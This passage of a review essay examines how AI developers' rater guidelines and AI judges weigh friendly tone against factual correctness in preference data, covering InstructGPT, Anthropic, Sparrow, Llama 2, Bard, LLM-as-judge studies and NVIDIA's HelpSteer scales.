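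Anthropic's longer instructions, on a separate page that crowdworkers could open from the task, were stricter than this suggests. Anthropic asked workers to fact-check specific claims, warned them to treat every web link with great suspicion, and told them in bold type not to reward the assistant for saying something false. So the researchers wrote a higher standard than they expected crowdworkers to apply. The terms of the work may explain part of the gap. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who usually supplied 80–85% of the regular team's weekly comparisons, earned money per task rather than per hour, which encouraged quick conversations. Anthropic also chose its regular crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and didn't measure how accurately they labeled.

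The longer instructions also deal with tone more carefully than OpenAI's excerpt does. In one worked example, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Anthropic discussed several possible answers:

- One says that the pets sound really cute and asks for a more detailed description. Anthropic called this friendly but indirect, because the assistant does not need the description to start helping.
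- Another promises that feeding the animals side by side always works and cites an invented statistic. Anthropic told crowdworkers that the advice was wrong and also overconfident.
- A third passes on tips from the assistant's son Cody, who supposedly knows all about animals. Anthropic called this misleading and dishonest, though it added that showing empathy is fine.
- The best answer recommends a slow, controlled introduction, with a safe space for each animal, and suggests a professional if serious problems arise.

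According to these instructions, the assistant should always be polite and friendly. Someone in a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise reply without chatter. Wang and colleagues later recommended, similarly, that reward models weight each quality according to the request. Anthropic's examples also separate friendliness from usefulness, which an instruction to be "friendly" would not do on its own.

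Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose a button near the middle of the scale if two answers were equally good or both had serious problems. It left comparisons with the weakest level of preference out of its training data. A crowdworker who found both answers false could therefore keep the pair out of that data, so that training wouldn't reward the more pleasantly worded of two wrong answers.

Even so, the reward model trained on these labels could prefer a polished answer that was wrong. Bai and colleagues tested it on comparisons written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose correctly on 86% of them. In the three cases where it was confidently wrong, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, sophisticated and misleading. The most extreme case involved a question about how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant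 said it did not know and suggested Google. In the other, it claimed to have searched Google and said that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second answer, although Anthropic had specifically warned crowdworkers about assistants that pretend to look things up.

This example does not prove that the crowdworkers' labels were at fault. Anthropic's own researchers wrote the misleading answer, while the reward model was trained only on answers written by models, so the text may have been unlike anything in its data. The example is still a good test for a ranking rule. Under OpenAI's final instructions, the false answer might qualify as much more helpful, and a general question about elections is not on the list of high-stakes topics. The ranking then depends on whether the answer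 is only slightly less truthful, which raters can judge only if they know the real numbers. Those who do would probably say it is worse than that, since its conclusion is that a winner needs nearly all the electors.

Bai and colleagues did not make honesty a main focus of this work because they thought other methods might train it more efficiently than human feedback alone. That is reasonable as long as those other methods are in use, but it also means their instructions should not serve as a model for labels meant to reflect whether a response is true.

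### A separate judgment for safety but not for truth

For Llama 2, Meta asked raters to judge safety separately from helpfulness. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes 1.4 million comparisons. In each, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and said how much better the chosen one was. Some comparisons were about helpfulness, meaning how well an answer fulfills the request and provides the information asked for, and others were about safety. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but unsafe. Meta gave raters different guidelines for the two judgments and trained a separate reward model on each.

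Truthfulness had no separate track. A rater could mark down a false answer for failing to provide the requested information. Bad medical, financial or legal advice could also count against safety, because Meta listed unqualified advice among its risks. But raters could penalize an ordinary mistake about history or computer code only through the broad judgment of helpfulness, where a pleasant manner also earns credit.

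In the safety comparisons, Meta's raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. After labeling, Meta used these separate records to exclude every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so those preferences did not reach the reward model. The same filter could remove pairs in which the rater preferred a false answer to a true one, but it would need a record of whether each answer was true, and Touvron and colleagues describe no such record.

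Meta asked the people who wrote example answers for the first stage of training to make them informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness before informativeness and helpfulness when a prompt could lead to trouble. Reviewers then decided which answers to accept. To pass, an answer had to fit the preceding conversation, follow the instructions in the prompt, contain no errors of grammar, spelling or writing, and avoid criminal, dangerous, abusive and sexually explicit content. Reviewers could also edit an answer to improve its structure or style. The published review criteria did not include factual accuracy, though reviewers may well have corrected false statements when they saw them.

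Meta's tests for new annotators had a similar emphasis. Candidates had to show good grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and then agree with Meta's staff on sensitive topics and on the quality of sample answers. These skills are useful for writing answers, but people who pass a strict writing test may also be especially responsive to good writing when they compare answers. Touvron and colleagues did not study this possible side effect.

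When Meta compared its finished models with competitors, it asked raters which answer was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". This wording includes honesty but does not rank the three qualities. On factual questions, raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT. The researchers noticed some cases in which both answers were correct and raters had chosen Llama 2's for its style. Such a choice is fair, but it means a model can win on factual questions without being more factual. Touvron and colleagues warn that the result does not measure how often either model makes things up.

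Meta has not published its full guidelines for preference labeling, so they may contain a rule about factual errors that the paper leaves out. The definition of helpfulness and the list for approving written answers are the best available evidence of what Meta put first.

The volunteer project OpenAssistant was more explicit about tone. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) lists making the assistant's answers "polite, helpful, concise, friendly, and safety-aware" as one of the three main aims of the project's guidelines. Two of these five qualities concern tone, and none is correctness. The project also addressed false answers by encouraging contributors to explain the weaknesses of automated assistants, including hallucination. That can make users more careful, but it gives raters no instruction for cases where the friendlier of two answers is wrong. The developers observed that models trained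 on the data behaved much as the guidelines described. If so, qualities named in guidelines have a good chance of ending up in the model, and leaving out correctness is risky.

### Questions about evidence before the choice

DeepMind made correctness a more explicit goal for Sparrow, its assistant for answering factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from the goals that the assistant should be helpful, correct and harmless. They used "correct" instead of "honest", the term Anthropic's researchers had used, because their methods did not address honesty directly. They then divided the three goals into 23 short rules, each of which a rater could understand without reading the others.

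Some of these rules cover false statements that raters might otherwise let pass, such as the assistant claiming to have a body or to have done something in the real world. Others restrict tone by forbidding the assistant to make threats or to claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. Sparrow therefore could not profess a feeling, which is a common way of sounding warm, but it could still express sympathy. In one conversation it told a user that it had no legs and could feel no pain, but could imagine how a bite from a giant rat would feel.

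Raters judged rule violations and preferences in separate tasks. In one task, a rater received a single rule, tried to make the assistant break it, and then judged whether it had. In the other, a rater saw several possible answers and picked the best after answering a set of questions. The rater first said whether the assistant should search the internet for this question, then judged whether each answer was plausible. If an answer came with a search result, the rater also judged whether the quoted evidence supported it. If it didn't, the rater judged whether quotations from the internet could support it.

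The procedure directs the rater's attention to correctness before they express a preference, and it shows the evidence next to the answer, so they can check a claim without leaving the task. This is an advantage over telling raters to be truthful and hoping they will look things up. But the procedure, as Glaese and colleagues describe it, does not require raters to rank supported answers above unsupported ones. A rater may mark an answer as unsupported and still choose it because it reads better.

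An answer can also be supported by the evidence shown and still be false. When a user asked which Shakespeare play theaters perform most, Sparrow named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and said it had been staged 118 times. The search result on the screen gave the same number, but the full web page made clear that the figure came from a sample of 1,000 productions. A careful rater who followed the instructions could reasonably have called the answer supported, because the excerpt didn't mention the sample.

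Dividing the work also caused a problem. Many of the people who chose the best answer had never done the task about rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes unknowingly picked answers that broke a rule. If a developer writes a correctness rule and shows it only to some raters, the others will keep choosing by their own standards. Sparrow's raters could at least report that all the answers in a comparison were poor. The developers used these reports to lower the scores of those answers, so that an answer did not look good just because it beat bad alternatives.

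### Accuracy under a deadline

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quotes Google's instructions for rating answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, using documents that contractors had shared with Bloomberg. Raters judged how helpful an answer was by qualities such as specificity, coherence and how recent its information was. They also had to make sure that it did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", based on what they already knew or a quick web search. Google told them that they did not need "to perform a rigorous fact check".

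One example in the guidelines was an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google classified the error as minor in the context of the question. That seems fair, and OpenAI's exception for answers only slightly less truthful would give the same result. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a former Google employee, objected that even small errors are troubling because they make false details look reliable. Her worry applies especially to training, because a rater may rightly forgive one wrong date, but a reward model trained on many such choices could learn that dates don't matter much.

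A rater has to find an error before deciding that it is minor. Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes, according to the documents, and contractors without special expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. One example in the instructions concerned evidence about the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rule that allows small errors is much safer for questions about a pop star than for questions about a drug. OpenAI's condition about high-stakes domains makes this distinction, but it only changes which answer the rater should prefer and doesn't give the rater more time.

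Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been on tasks about tone, presentation or other attributes. In principle, a rater can score only tone without harm, as long as somebody else checks the facts and the developer keeps the two scores apart. But the contractors told Alba that they heard nothing from Google directly and did not know where their feedback went. Raters who do not know which quality to judge are likely to fall back on a general impression, which removes the benefit of separate tasks. Google also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and that it had other ways to improve accuracy.

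In a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a worker who joined the contractor GlobalLogic in spring 2024 said that she saw a prompt with two answers, chose the one that best fit the guidelines, and rated any violations. Her projects included Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Asking raters which answer best fits a set of guidelines leaves less room for personal taste than asking which is more helpful. However, the treatment of tone and correctness then depends entirely on the guidelines, and her description doesn't include how Google ranked the possible violations.

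### Rules for the model instead of the rater

OpenAI now publishes its priorities in the Model Spec, a long public document on how the models in its products should behave. The October 2025 version is meant to make those models useful and safe and to meet the needs of users and developers (OpenAI, 2025). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say it covers default behavior on honesty, factuality, personality and style, among much else. So it sets standards for both correctness and tone, but for a model writing an answer rather than a person comparing two answers.

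OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This is the best-known ordering in the document, and it determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict, but it does not by itself determine whether a warm answer with a mistake is better than a plain answer without one.

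OpenAI expects the Model Spec's preamble to help when it is unclear how to apply the document. Someone labeling preferences by the chain of command would still have to decide how serious an error must be to outweigh a friendlier tone. OpenAI's old instructions for InstructGPT gave more usable guidance on this through three conditions and a list of high-stakes topics.

The table compares the instructions in order of publication. "Checking facts" refers to what the developer asked raters to do, which may differ from what they did.

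| Instructions | What comes first | Tone | Checking facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Helpfulness in training; truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations | Clear language counts as helpful, kindness as harmless | No lookup required in the published excerpt; separate mark for hallucination |
| Anthropic (2022) | The "more helpful and honest" answer, largely as the rater understands it | Polite and friendly, without idle chatter or overconfidence | Longer instructions ask for checks of specific claims; researchers expected few |
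| Sparrow (2022) | The best answer overall, after questions about plausibility and evidence | No threats and no claims to have feelings | Rater compares the answer with a search result on the screen |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | No order among the five qualities named as an aim | Polite and friendly | Correctness not among the five qualities |
| Lambert (2023) | Whatever the rater personally finds more useful | No rule | Light research on unfamiliar topics, or skip the task |
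| Google Bard (2023) | Helpfulness, along with a check for misleading content | A separate task for some raters, according to Google | Own knowledge or a quick search |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Helpfulness or safety, in separate judgments | Full preference guidelines unpublished | Not on the published list for approving written answers |
| Model Spec (2025) | A chain of command for conflicting instructions | Defaults for the model's personality and style | Defaults on honesty and factuality for models, not a procedure for raters |

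## Whether raters follow a ranking rule

Writing "truthfulness before helpfulness" into a guideline may not change which answers raters choose. To test whether it does, a developer would have to show the same answers to two groups of raters and give the rule to only one group. Developers more often report a simpler statistic, how often raters agree with each other.

### What agreement can show

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken OpenAI's screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of about 320 pairs. Guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement.

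Low agreement suggests that people are applying different standards. High agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose that each rater, working alone, picks the correct answer with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement rate of 72.6% fits q = 0.84 and q = 0.16 equally well, because raters who choose the wrong answer 84% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who choose the right one 84% of the time. Across a whole dataset, q is surely closer to 0.84, since most pairs do not set tone against correctness. But for the pairs that do, the agreement rate cannot show whether raters favored tone or correctness.

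A good rule can lower agreement between raters. If 90% of raters choose a warm but wrong answer over a correct one, two raters picked at random agree 82% of the time. If a new rule leads some of them to check for correctness and half now choose the correct answer, agreement falls to 50% although the labels have improved.

Anthropic's largest reward model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training presumably averaged out some mistakes made by individual crowdworkers, but not mistakes they had in common.

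The finished models are no better as evidence for a rule. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks based on a supplied text, but OpenAI's raters had put helpfulness first when they labeled its training data. They may have marked down false answers as unhelpful, and the contractors' example answers may also have reduced fabrication. OpenAI never trained two models on labels that differed only in the raters' instructions, so nobody knows what a truth-first rule would have added. Similarly, Bai and colleagues presume that telling crowdworkers "lying isn't helpful" explains why Anthropic's models became somewhat more honest, but this is a guess because there was no comparison group without that instruction.

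### Changing what raters see, learn and are asked

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to different instructions, though the task involved a simple driving game rather than written answers. Participants first learned which objects and moves earned or lost points, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge paths by the points collected along them, and others by the quality of the driver's decisions. These standards can conflict because a vehicle may pick up a coin while heading away from a much more valuable goal.

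The researchers tried three ways to move people's choices toward an intended standard. They displayed each path's score on that standard, trained people to calculate the score, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The table shows whether choices moved toward the standard, compared with a control group.

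| What changed | People per group | Toward points collected | Toward decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed with each path | 39–43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Training, then the same game | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small significant shift | Small shift, not significant |

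A one-line ranking rule is probably closer to the new question than to the training, which included a worked example and practice with feedback. The groups that saw the scores used them, even though the researchers never told them to. This suggests that showing raters the relevant information may influence them more than telling them what to value. However, the comparison between methods is loose because each had its own experiment, and groups of nine are too small to rule out a useful effect of wording.

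Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to where the vehicle would end up. The question moved choices significantly toward decision quality, but not toward the intended standard. Following a standard more closely also did not always produce a better reward model. People trained to count points followed that standard well, but a reward model that assumed the same standard learned the game relatively poorly from their choices.

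Participants in the driving game could see everything they needed to apply the standard. Someone rating an answer about tax law often lacks the information to judge whether it is true, so a rule about truth may require something the rater can't do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not measure tone.

Raters' beliefs about a system matter, as do their instructions about what to value. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched videos that made a self-driving car look safe or unsafe, then compared examples of driving. The videos significantly changed their preferences. Similarly, raters who expect an assistant to be reliable might check it less, though an experiment on driving cannot confirm that.

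### How raters settle conflicts without a rule

If a guideline lists several principles without ranking them, each rater has to decide which takes priority. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, illustrate this with a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer assures the user that they are perfectly healthy, another mentions depression, diabetes and a possible brain tumor, and others recommend a doctor. The rater's choice depends on whether they put accuracy, referral to an expert or calming the user first.

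To measure such priorities, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair followed each principle better. They applied this to two public datasets of human choices about safety, one of them Anthropic's. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers. For any two principles c and c′, the researchers then calculated

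supremacy of c over c′ = P(rater sides with c, given that c and c′ favor different answers).

This measure would be a good way to test a ranking rule. If raters always put correctness before friendliness, the supremacy of correctness over friendliness would be 1. The rule's effect would be the difference in supremacy with and without the rule, measured on the same pairs.

Buyl and colleagues also looked at pairs where at least one principle favored an answer and no principle favored the other. Raters still chose the unfavored answer in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. The researchers call such choices arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a philosophical response to their work, says they misread or ignore the text of the principles. Both descriptions seem too harsh. The raters had never seen these 21 principles, they may have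 had good reasons that were not on the list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. The figures therefore do not measure how often raters break a rule they were given.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to explain why raters' choices are unstable. They argue that people often have no settled opinion about what they are asked to judge, so they form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. The word "helpful" makes this easy, because one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If they are right, the same rater might reward a warm but partly wrong answer for its warmth one day and penalize it for its error another. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant trained on such ratings could learn to say what comforts patients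 in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

Their evidence shows that ratings are unstable, but it is only an indirect test of this explanation. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference and 14 to raters forming one on the spot. Since they selected only inconsistent ratings, these counts do not show how common either problem is among all ratings.

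In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, 16.7% of ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. The judgments changed with the wording, which fits the idea of salience better. But Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary the raters' instructions or the tone of the answers in these analyses.

They propose designing the rating task better, repeating some items to check consistency, and giving unstable responses less weight or leaving them out. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the resulting reward model. A ranking rule would be a natural way to draw raters' attention to correctness on every pair. Hosking's study offers some indirect support for this, since crowdworkers who had worked through a list of errors gave overall scores that tracked most errors more closely. Repeated items would not catch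 every problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "supportive" will pass any consistency check.

### AI raters with stated criteria

Developers can give an AI rater the same pair of responses under many instructions at little cost, and it doesn't get tired. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) gave AI raters five criteria: completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The raters stated a preference on each criterion and overall, with no instruction about which criterion mattered most.

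Averaged over four AI raters, an assistant's style score had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall score. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations do not prove that style decided the verdicts, because better assistants tend to be better in several ways at once, and a rater that already favors an answer may also score its style highly, as in the halo effect.

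In a second experiment, the researchers edited one assistant's answers. When they changed one important fact in each answer, for instance by replacing "always" with "never", the assistant's score fell by 13%. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep every factual claim, the score fell by 96%. Making the answers extremely brief lowered the score by 63%.

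The two changes were not equally large, since the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. The AI rater, also GPT-4o-mini, may have missed many of the errors, and an error it missed could not affect its verdict, however much weight it gave to correctness. The rater also had no ranking rule to disobey. The experiment is better evidence that a list of criteria without priorities lets the rater decide how to weight them.

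A stated list also does not ensure that the verdict follows from the scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that predicts each overall verdict o from the same rater's scores f₁ to f_k on the separate criteria:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β_k f_k + error.

A second version adds squares and products of the scores, and the result comes from whichever version fits better. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% of the variation in those of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A low figure means that something other than the listed criteria, or randomness, drives the verdict. A high figure doesn't prove that the rater follows the ranking rule, because a rater whose verdict depended entirely on its style score would reach 100%.

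*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review, also reports that AI raters frequently use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the description of each level. The change affected every AI rater to some degree, and a larger Qwen model did worse than a smaller one on four of five benchmarks. Asking AI raters to explain their verdicts may not reveal the problem, since *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that they rarely mention the irrelevant cues that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's students also failed to recognize that the teacher's warmth had affected their ratings.

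### Whether instructions remove the pull of style

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested nine ways of prompting or combining AI raters, using five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. "Style" in this study means formatting, not tone. When two answers had the same content, four of the five models strongly preferred the one with headings, lists and bold type, scoring between 0.40 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted answer. Two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, which is about 0.14 on the same scale if there were no ties.

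One of the nine methods asked the model to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving its verdict. On 400 ordinary comparisons, this changed agreement with human labels by between −1 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Requiring step-by-step analysis worked better for some models. It cut Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49, and raised its accuracy from 74% to 87% on pairs where the worse answer was superficially appealing. Soumik recommends either removing formatting differences or telling AI raters to ignore them. None of the nine methods tested that instruction on its own.

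Part of *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tests how tone affects AI raters. The researchers took pairs of answers that humans had already labeled and used a language model to make the worse answer more assertive, more flattering or more emotional, and to remove the same trait from the better answer. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. The table shows how often an AI rater that had chosen correctly before the rewriting chose wrongly afterward.

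| AI rater | Assertive | Flattering or agreeing | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0, trained specifically to judge | 68.4% | 45.4% | 51.4% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

The stronger general-purpose models resisted tone much better, and even the remaining percentages overstate its effect. Across all twelve biases in the study, the changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so much of its switching looks like inconsistency. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a clear shift toward the worse answer.

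Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem through training rather than instructions. They trained a small Qwen model on pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive manner. Across all twelve biases, the model's rate of switching to the wrong answer fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these pairs reduced it only to 20.7%.

A correctness-first rule requires raters to catch errors as well as ignore tone. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI raters judge more consistently when they first write their own rubric, but a consistent rater can still miss errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether seven AI raters could ignore changes in tone and respond to changes in meaning. Some edits changed only an answer's register, such as how formal it sounded, and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed its meaning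 slightly and should have changed the verdict. Raters that scored 0.945 for stability under the first kind of edit scored only 0.319 for responsiveness to the second.

The raters tended to notice when an edit made a claim broader, but largely missed it when one made a claim more definite. Pressing them to be accurate had opposite effects on their sensitivity to these two changes. An instruction to put accuracy first may therefore make an AI rater better at catching one kind of overstatement and worse at catching the other.

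## Separate scales for correctness and other qualities

Under a ranking rule, raters must weigh one quality against another. With separate scales, they score correctness, clarity and other qualities one at a time, and the developer decides afterward how much each score should count. In the toy model, a separate scale for correctness removed the effect of the rater's liking for a warm tone but not the halo effect. The method therefore depends on how well raters can score each quality independently.

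### The five HelpSteer scales

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a dataset of this kind and the instructions for its raters. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) created *HelpSteer* to keep models from learning to write longer answers instead of more useful ones. When they trained models on OpenAssistant's data, they also found some answers that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy. HelpSteer's raters therefore gave every answer five scores, each from 0 to 4.

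| Scale | What it covers | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the essence of the request | Fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | No mistakes or inventions, and everything the request requires | All wrong, or the task not attempted | Fully accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent in content and style, without repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and consistent |
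| Complexity | Difficulty of the vocabulary and sentences | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, given the request | As short as possible | Very long, wordy or detailed |

On the correctness scale, a 3 allows small omissions but no misleading or invented information. A 2 means a mix of right and wrong, and a 1 means mostly wrong or incomplete. One minor invention should therefore limit an answer to a 2, which is stricter than OpenAI's exception for answers that are only slightly less truthful. On the complexity and verbosity scales, by contrast, a high score is neither good nor bad.

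The correctness scale combines truth with completeness, so an accurate answer can still score low. In one of NVIDIA's examples for raters, the prompt supplied a paragraph about blue light and eye damage and asked for a two-sentence summary. One answer copied the paragraph's first sentence. NVIDIA scored it 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, although the sentence was accurate. A thorough answer with an error and a short, true answer with gaps could both receive a 2, so the score alone does not show whether an answer contains anything false.

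None of the five scales measures warmth, praise or confidence. Coherence includes consistency of style, and friendly chatter would raise the verbosity score. Wang and colleagues included complexity partly because people tend to trust experts, so it may capture some of what makes an answer sound authoritative. But a rater who is charmed by an answer can record that only under helpfulness. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the dataset whether charming answers received undeserved marks for correctness, unless they measure charm separately.

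NVIDIA hired about 200 raters in the United States through Scale AI, a data vendor. Candidates took English tests and a training course, which ended with a test on 35 sample answers. The raters then scored answers from a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which wrote four for each of 10,459 prompts. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA did its own checks before keeping 37,120 rated answers. Many of the prompts included a text to summarize, rewrite or search for information, so raters could check those answers against that text.

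Raters scored each answer on its own. This saves work, because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of answers. It also keeps a plain answer from looking cold next to a warm one. However, a rater who sees only one answer can't notice that it contradicts another, which would show that at least one of them is wrong.

### Why correctness and helpfulness rise together

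In HelpSteer, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Together, those four scales explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness and coherence strongly influence how helpful an answer seems, while verbosity and complexity matter much less.

Correctness accounts for nearly all of that 73.0%. The square of its correlation, 0.8525², is 72.7%, so the other three scales add only 0.3 percentage points. Coherence can have a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness and still add so little only if it overlaps heavily with correctness. If x is the correlation between coherence and correctness, the extra variation that coherence explains is

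(0.635 − 0.853x)² / (1 − x²),

and this cannot exceed about 0.003. That puts x between roughly 0.70 and 0.79. Raters who scored an answer high for correctness usually scored it high for clarity too.

Ratings for correctness and other qualities may be highly correlated because raters care about correctness and the same answers tend to be both correct and clear. The halo effect could also produce high correlations, as could overlapping definitions, since an answer that doesn't attempt the task should get a 0 for both correctness and helpfulness. We cannot determine from the correlations alone how much each of these contributes.

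Having different people score different scales would help. Suppose that rater i gives the scores

correctness = c + s + gᵢ and helpfulness = u + s + gᵢ,

where c and u are the answer's real correctness and usefulness, s is the impression it makes on everybody, and gᵢ is this rater's personal impression. If these impressions are unrelated to c and u and to each other, the covariance between the two scores (how far they vary together) is cov(c, u) + var(s) + var(g) when one person gives both. It falls to cov(c, u) + var(s) when two people each give one. The difference is the personal part of the halo.

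The shared part, s, remains. It is probably the more important part for tone, because a warm answer is likely to appeal to most raters. To measure s, researchers would have to present the same claims in different tones, or compare the correctness scores with an independent fact-check to see whether warm answers score higher than their accuracy warrants.

### More raters and better forms

A year later, NVIDIA revised the process for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three raters, from a team of about 1,000 in the US, scored each answer, whereas HelpSteer had used one. Each rater scored two answers to the same prompt in succession, which helped them apply the scale consistently. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the answers were on average three times as long as those in HelpSteer.

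The new form also separated some of the problems that the correctness scale had combined. Raters could tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and a false premise in the prompt. They also marked how confident they were in their correctness score, choosing "not confident" if they could not verify a key claim. This let them admit they didn't know, whereas raters for InstructGPT sometimes had to guess. NVIDIA trained its reward model to predict the five scores, but not which boxes raters ticked.

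Other additions discouraged raters from letting one quality affect the score for another. An answer that declines because it has no internet access should score higher than one that makes up facts. A wrong answer can still be succinct. In one example, NVIDIA gives a 3 for coherence and a 0 for correctness to an answer that calls eczema a sign that "both your body and soul may be tainted".

The table compares the two datasets. Agreement between raters is 1 if they always give the same score and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Large differences between scores lower it more than small ones. "Start" refers to the first batch of HelpSteer2 ratings and "end" to the published data.

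| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, start | Agreement, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Because the correlation for verbosity is near zero, a reward model trained on these scores is unlikely to learn to favor long answers. Wang and colleagues say the correlation for correctness is higher because almost all the answers were now coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so the facts mattered more. The answers also varied more in quality than before, which tends to raise correlations by itself.

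The figure of 0.94 is so high that the two scores can hardly be independent judgments. If single raters agree at 0.79, the average of three raters has a reliability of about

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92.

If a rater's errors on the two scales were unrelated, the correlation between average correctness and average helpfulness could not exceed about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. This rough calculation suggests that raters who overrate an answer's correctness also tend to overrate its helpfulness. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would overlooked mistakes, because a rater who misses one will honestly score the answer too high on both scales.

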